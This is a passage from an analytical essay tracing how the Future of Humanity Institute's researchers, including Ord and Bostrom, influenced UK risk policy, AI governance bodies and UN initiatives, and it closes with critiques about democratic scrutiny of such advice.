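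On risk management, *Future Proof* added to Ord's plan a permanent team to rehearse disasters and look for weaknesses (£800,000 a year) and a regulator for defence software (£5 million a year). It also proposed that the Treasury lower the discount rate it uses to give less weight to future costs and benefits. At the standard rate of 3.5%, a loss of £1 million in 30 years' time counts as about £356,000 today. Part of that rate reflects a simple preference for the present over the future, and *Future Proof* proposed setting that part to zero. This was the report's clearest application of longtermism, although it defended the change as fairness to children and grandchildren.

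The most expensive item was free or subsidised computing power for research on AI safety and socially beneficial uses of AI, at £35 million a year. Academics could not afford the computers behind recent advances, so companies' priorities were shaping the research. *Future Proof* also called for more funding, without giving an amount, for work on how to give AI systems the right goals, keep them reliable in unfamiliar conditions, understand their inner workings, and verify their safety when the stakes are high. Its stated annual costs add up to about £53 million, with some double counting, because Ord's £8.26 million already included money to track AI and hire AI experts.

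### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The Lords risk committee published its report in December 2021, after hearing 85 witnesses, including Millett and Nelson. It recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer to lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would set standards, audit departments and commission research. It also criticised the Treasury's discount rates for favouring short-term gains.

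FHI and its allies had good access to this House of Lords committee. Three members had links to the Cambridge centre, and two of them, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages. Letwin had endorsed it there too, and the committee quotes him just before recommending the new office. But others had also called for a body to hold the government to account, and in the same passage the committee quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the nuclear industry's Tim Stone and the engineer Brian Collins in support of one.

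The committee's design also differed slightly from Ord's, because it combined oversight and audit in one office and he kept them apart. The title of Chief Risk Officer appears in his working paper and in *Future Proof*, but not in the summary of the plan that he sent to the Lords. The committee may well have taken the title from FHI, but this can't be proved from the title alone because it was already common in business.

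In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability but promised only "further consideration" of both the office and the officer. They worried that a new post might weaken the accountability of those already responsible for each risk. Ord had tried to prevent this by leaving responsibility for the risks with departments, but the concern is reasonable, since ministers might well become less vigilant if a risk officer seemed to be in charge.

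The same reply is the best evidence against FHI having had a large influence. Ministers wrote that they had identified many of the committee's improvements separately, through their own reviews and a National Audit Office report on COVID-19. They planned to appoint a head of the risk management profession by April 2022, and said that work came from two other reviews and the Commons Public Accounts Committee. Ministers credited these other sources by name, even though governments like to present good ideas as their own.

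The pandemic was still the main argument when the House of Lords (2023) debated the committee's report that January. The opening speaker contrasted the 100 deaths predicted with the 211,000 that followed.

The table sets the main proposals in *Future Proof* beside the nearest government action.

| Recommendation | Nearest government action | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer | Head of Resilience, under the Resilience Framework of December 2022 | Indirect: the Lords committee proposed a similar post, but ministers credited other reviews |
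| Tracking of AI progress | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 (AI Security Institute since February 2025) | Leung became its chief technology officer, but ChatGPT is the likelier cause |
| No AI in nuclear command | Joint promise with the US and France to keep human control, 2022 | Weak: a US commission had made a similar proposal |
| Computing power for AI research | AI Research Resource, 2023 | Weak: the US was already studying the idea |
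| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Council of the same name, in the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 | Suggestive: the name matches |
| Screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance, October 2024 | Weak: others had long proposed it |
| Lower discount rate | Promise to explore investment in resilience, March 2022 | None in the government's reply |

The Head of Resilience is a much weaker version of Ord's Chief Risk Officer, because the post sits inside the Cabinet Office and has no independent institute to audit it. The National Risk Register of August 2023 disclosed much more of the classified assessment than earlier editions had, but this was more a response to the Lords' complaints about secrecy than to anything in the three-lines model. The new government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 emphasised measuring the country's resilience and involving the public, and did not create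 Ord's institute.

The AI Security Institute goes well beyond what *Future Proof* proposed. *Future Proof* suggested a modest monitoring team, perhaps within the government's data ethics centre or the Alan Turing Institute, while the AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models itself. The government created it a year after the release of ChatGPT, when AI had become a subject for prime ministers. *Future Proof* had not persuaded anyone to build such a body in the 17 months before that release. The report probably contributed by helping to prepare people and ideas that ministers could use once they wanted to act.

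The National AI Strategy of September 2021 is better evidence of influence on AI policy. In the strategy, the government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. Neither ChatGPT, which did not yet exist, nor the pandemic can explain that statement. *Future Proof*, published three months earlier, had named the strategy as a target. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere were making the same argument, so the credit probably belongs to a small community of which FHI was a leading member.

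Of the specific proposals, the Biosecurity Leadership Council seems the most likely to have influenced the government, which adopted both the idea and the name two years after *Future Proof* suggested them. But *Future Proof* modelled the council on the government's existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, and civil servants could have done the same on their own.

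## Advisory roles and work for the United Nations and other bodies

### Bostrom at the United Nations, 2015

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark briefed delegates on AI at the UN's headquarters in New York, at a side event held during the 70th session of the General Assembly. Sandberg incorrectly describes Bostrom's talk as an address to the Assembly itself. Georgia's UN mission organised the event with UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice. About 130 people from more than 65 countries came, according to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). The event was mainly about how countries should plan for accidents and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

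UNICRI, the host, wanted delegates to think about terrorists who might use autonomous machines to deliver a chemical or biological weapon. Bostrom, the speaker, talked instead about the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI system far more capable than humans does what its makers intend. He said that the obvious solutions tend to fail on closer examination, and that engineers would need a working one before they built such a system.

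Gizmodo reported that Bostrom asked diplomats for three things. He wanted a research field devoted to the control problem that could attract top mathematicians and computer scientists, close collaboration between safety researchers and AI developers, and a commitment from everyone involved to a "common good principle". Under this principle, long-range AI projects would aim to benefit all of humanity, not just individuals or companies. Governments could have funded the research, but the other two requests were mostly for scientists and companies to act on.

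UNICRI later set up a Centre on AI and Robotics, and UNICRI (2016) listed the session with Bostrom and Tegmark among its activities at the General Assembly. But the talk probably did little to bring about the centre, because UNICRI already had a programme on the security implications of AI when they spoke.

Bostrom told the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2018 that it was too early for governments to try to regulate superintelligence, according to TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018). In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) listed considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in other areas. They called their method a "vector field" because it gives a government a direction to move in from whatever position it already holds. For example, superintelligence could make the world so rich that a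 government of any political colour would have more reason than usual to ensure that everyone got a share. They left concrete measures for later work, which was reasonable so far ahead of the technology but gave officials little to act on. Less than six years after the Dubai summit, Bostrom was asking MPs for AI to be tested before release.

### The report for Finland

In 2016 Finland's foreign ministry paid for a study of what diplomats could do about existential risk. The Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, published the report in January 2017. The report was launched at the Finnish Embassy in London.

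They began with 107 ideas from their own brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford, and a joint session of FHI and Cambridge researchers. After removing duplicates and proposals that were too vague, too narrow or of no use to diplomats, each member of the team scored the rest for difficulty, value and the resources already going into them. The best 15 and two others went forward for closer study. The team cut these to six and then, with advice from specialists, to three:

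1. Develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space.
2. Plan and rehearse an international response to a severe engineered pandemic.
3. Build attention to existential risk, and support for reducing it, among governments and international bodies.

None of the three is specifically about AI, which is surprising for an institute whose director had just become famous for warning about it. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) described superintelligence as a possible existential risk and cited a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, but none of the proposals that the team shortlisted and described was devoted to AI. The University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of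 the most pressing possible existential risks, and did not mention AI.

The selection method may explain the omission. The team excluded proposals that mattered mainly to one research community, as most ideas for making AI safe did in 2016. A proposal to increase funding for existential risk research, which would have helped AI safety, reached the final six, but the team dropped it after feedback at a workshop. The choice of workshop participants may also have mattered. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in a note on one workshop that participants had often given low ratings to direct measures, such as larger food stockpiles, and that this might reflect "the bias of the expertise in the room".

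For the third recommendation, the authors suggested a General Assembly resolution, further reports, training courses for diplomats, a political representative for future generations, and a UN office for existential risk. They wrote that all of these could happen "and yet lead to no tangible results", and warned that a weak UN office might let other officials feel that the risks were no longer their problem. British ministers raised much the same objection to a Chief Risk Officer five years later.

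### The AI governance team's advice

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was more useful to a government that wanted to know what AI might do in the near future. It covered only about the next five years, so it hardly discussed superintelligence. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge led its 26 authors, who also included OpenAI staff.

Much of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is about how AI could reduce the work needed to carry out an attack. A criminal who wants to trick people into opening a dangerous email can send one crude message to a million people, or research a single victim and write something convincing. If AI does the research and writing, the criminal can send a million convincing messages. The report applies similar reasoning to drone attacks and political propaganda.

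*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse, and bring a wider range of experts into the discussion. It recommended that AI researchers consider misuse when deciding what to study and publish, and copy good practice from computer security. None of its four main recommendations was for a new law. The clearest sign that the report had any effect came in February 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing fears of misuse. Some OpenAI staff had helped write the report, so they may just as easily have brought the idea to FHI's workshop as learned it there.

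Jeffrey Ding, another member of the team, published a study of China's AI capabilities in 2018. In Sandberg's view, the study debunked several misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. In June 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and questioned claims that China was about to overtake the United States. His advice was useful to anyone worried about an AI race, because a government that overestimates its rival has more reason to hurry.

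Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues tried to turn Bostrom's common good principle into a binding promise. Under their 2020 "windfall clause", an AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. Companies would sign it voluntarily, so governments would have little to do.

The team's dealings with the European Union are harder to assess. Sandberg records that Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, but does not say when, or what he advised. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include the team's 2020 response to a European Commission white paper. The white paper proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI and led to the EU's AI Act. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses, so the effect of any one would be difficult to trace. Sandberg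 also prints a photograph of Bostrom talking to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. The caption dates it to 2024, after the negotiators had reached their political agreement.

### Ord's ideas at the United Nations

Ord wrote two essays on existential risk for the Human Development Report, one of the UN's best-known publications, in which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by income, health and education. The first, *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord 2020), was a seven-page essay in the 2020 edition, *The next frontier* (UNDP 2020), which was about the pressure people put on the planet. The essay treated existential risk partly as a question of sustainability, an idea that UN officials already accepted. Ord told the Future of Humanity Institute that the UN did a lot about individual dangers such as nuclear weapons but less about existential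 risk as a whole. He took up the same theme in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord 2022), written for a later edition. UNDP says the report's findings are not its official position, so neither essay committed the UN to anything.

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for reforming the UN. He called for more work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, a regular report on global risks, a special envoy for future generations, and a declaration on present generations' duties to them. All he said about AI was that a future agreement on digital technology might promote regulation in line with shared values. Sandberg writes that Ord advised Guterres's office on existential risk and future generations. Ord probably had some influence on the passages about existential risk, given the timing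 and the overlap in subject.

Ord may have helped to revive the proposals for future generations, but he didn't introduce them to the UN. As the Global Priorities Project noted, UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and the Secretary-General's office considered a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013.

UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, but it only takes note of the proposal for an envoy. They adopted it with the Pact for the Future, which opens with a warning about rising catastrophic and existential risks. In an annex to the Pact, they committed to an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The UN's own advisory body on AI had recommended both, so the ideas need not have come from FHI.

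The Global Priorities Project had suggested that the UN's disaster-risk office host a team on existential risk, and the office has since taken some interest in the subject. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review published a year after FHI closed, the Cambridge researchers Sundaram and Mani (2025) thank a member of the office for help with drafting.

Ord's most prominent reader was the British Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) compared humanity to a 16-year-old and quoted the line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", both from Ord's *The Precipice*. But Johnson was arguing for cuts in carbon emissions before the Glasgow climate summit, and he mentioned AI only as a way to improve food production. Ord's priorities are different, since he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe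 from climate change in the next century at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Johnson's interest in AI predated the book. In 2019 he gave the General Assembly a speech about new technology that included a joke about "pink-eyed terminators".

### Private advice and government careers

Ord's biographies list many more advisory roles than his publications do. The longest list, on the website Edge, includes the World Economic Forum, the US National Intelligence Council and five of the seven bodies below. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* has a shorter list. Neither list gives dates, subjects or results.

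| Body | Who reports the advice | Related public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's office | Sandberg | Similar ideas in *Our Common Agenda* |
| World Health Organization | Edge, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Biographies only |
| World Bank | Edge | Biographies only |
| OECD | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | A profile on the OECD's website that mentions no advice |
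| UK Prime Minister's Office | Edge, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Johnson's quotation, which shows familiarity with Ord's work |
| UK Cabinet Office | Edge | Ord's published plan for the risk system it ran |
| UK Government Office for Science | Edge | Ord's 2014 chapter in the chief scientific adviser's report |

Of these, the advice to the Government Office for Science is the best supported, because the chapter shows that the office's head wanted Ord's views on existential risk. The advice to the World Health Organization and the World Bank may not have been about AI. Ord's earlier research was on global health and poverty, as OECD's *Toby Ord* describes, and both bodies had obvious reasons to consult him about those subjects.

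Sandberg also writes that several junior researchers were seconded to government to advise on technology policy, but does not name them or their departments. GovAI's biography of Markus Anderljung lists one such secondment, to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. During the pandemic, FHI's forecasting project provided analysis for officials from several governments, which Sandberg also does not name.

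Several former FHI staff later took government or advisory roles. Jade Leung, an early member of the AI governance team, became the UK Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025 while serving as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Anderljung, by then at the independent GovAI, vice-chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, FHI alumnus Jason Matheny had earlier run the intelligence agencies' research funding body and worked in the Biden White House.

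These appointments show that FHI recruited and trained people whom governments later wanted, but they are weaker evidence that governments wanted FHI's views. Leung, for example, had worked at OpenAI before joining the government, and few people in Whitehall had experience inside a leading AI company.

### The objection about democratic scrutiny

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. They argued that defining an existential catastrophe requires a view of what humanity's future should be like. On Bostrom's definition, a peaceful civilisation that lasted for millions of years but never developed advanced technology might count as an existential catastrophe because it would fall permanently short of its potential, even though many people would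 call it a success.

Cremer and Kemp traced such definitions to a combination of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Few people hold all three views, so officials who take advice about "existential risk" as neutral expertise may adopt the values of a small and unrepresentative group without noticing. Cremer and Kemp also feared that talk of extinction could justify emergency powers. They cited Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might make devastation almost certain unless the world coordinated to prevent it. Bostrom had considered extreme surveillance as one way to do so. They wanted a more diverse field and a larger role for public deliberation. They said some colleagues had urged them not to publish for fear of offending funders.

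In September 2023, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico on links between effective altruism and the British government's new AI taskforce. A month later, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on Horizon, an American nonprofit that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, which had also been FHI's largest donor and had given OpenAI $30 million. Critics in Bordelon's article said the fellows drew attention away from present harms and towards rules that would suit the leading companies. Horizon denied that it steered its fellows' policy work. Both articles concerned the network of donors and researchers to which FHI belonged, though neither was mainly about FHI.

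The criticism of the field's values is a good one, but much of FHI's advice does not depend on those values. A minister with no interest in the far future could still want to rehearse for an engineered pandemic, or to test AI systems for their ability to help build weapons. The report for Finland accepted that people could reasonably disagree with its ethical argument. It also counted global totalitarianism as an existential risk and said that a long future under a brutal world state might be worse than extinction, which gave governments a reason to guard against the abuse of emergency powers.

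FHI's researchers also had their own democratic argument, that someone has to speak for people not yet born. This is a fair point about elections, but it does not give any particular group the right to speak for future people, who cannot dismiss an adviser who misrepresents them.

Public testimony is easier to challenge than private advice. Pia Hüsch could object to Bostrom's evidence in front of MPs in 2023, but nobody outside the Prime Minister's Office had the same chance to answer Ord. Readers also cannot tell from Sandberg's account of the secondments which policies the researchers worked on or who paid their salaries. Departments could remedy much of this by publishing the names, subjects and funding of all their outside advisers, including those from AI companies.
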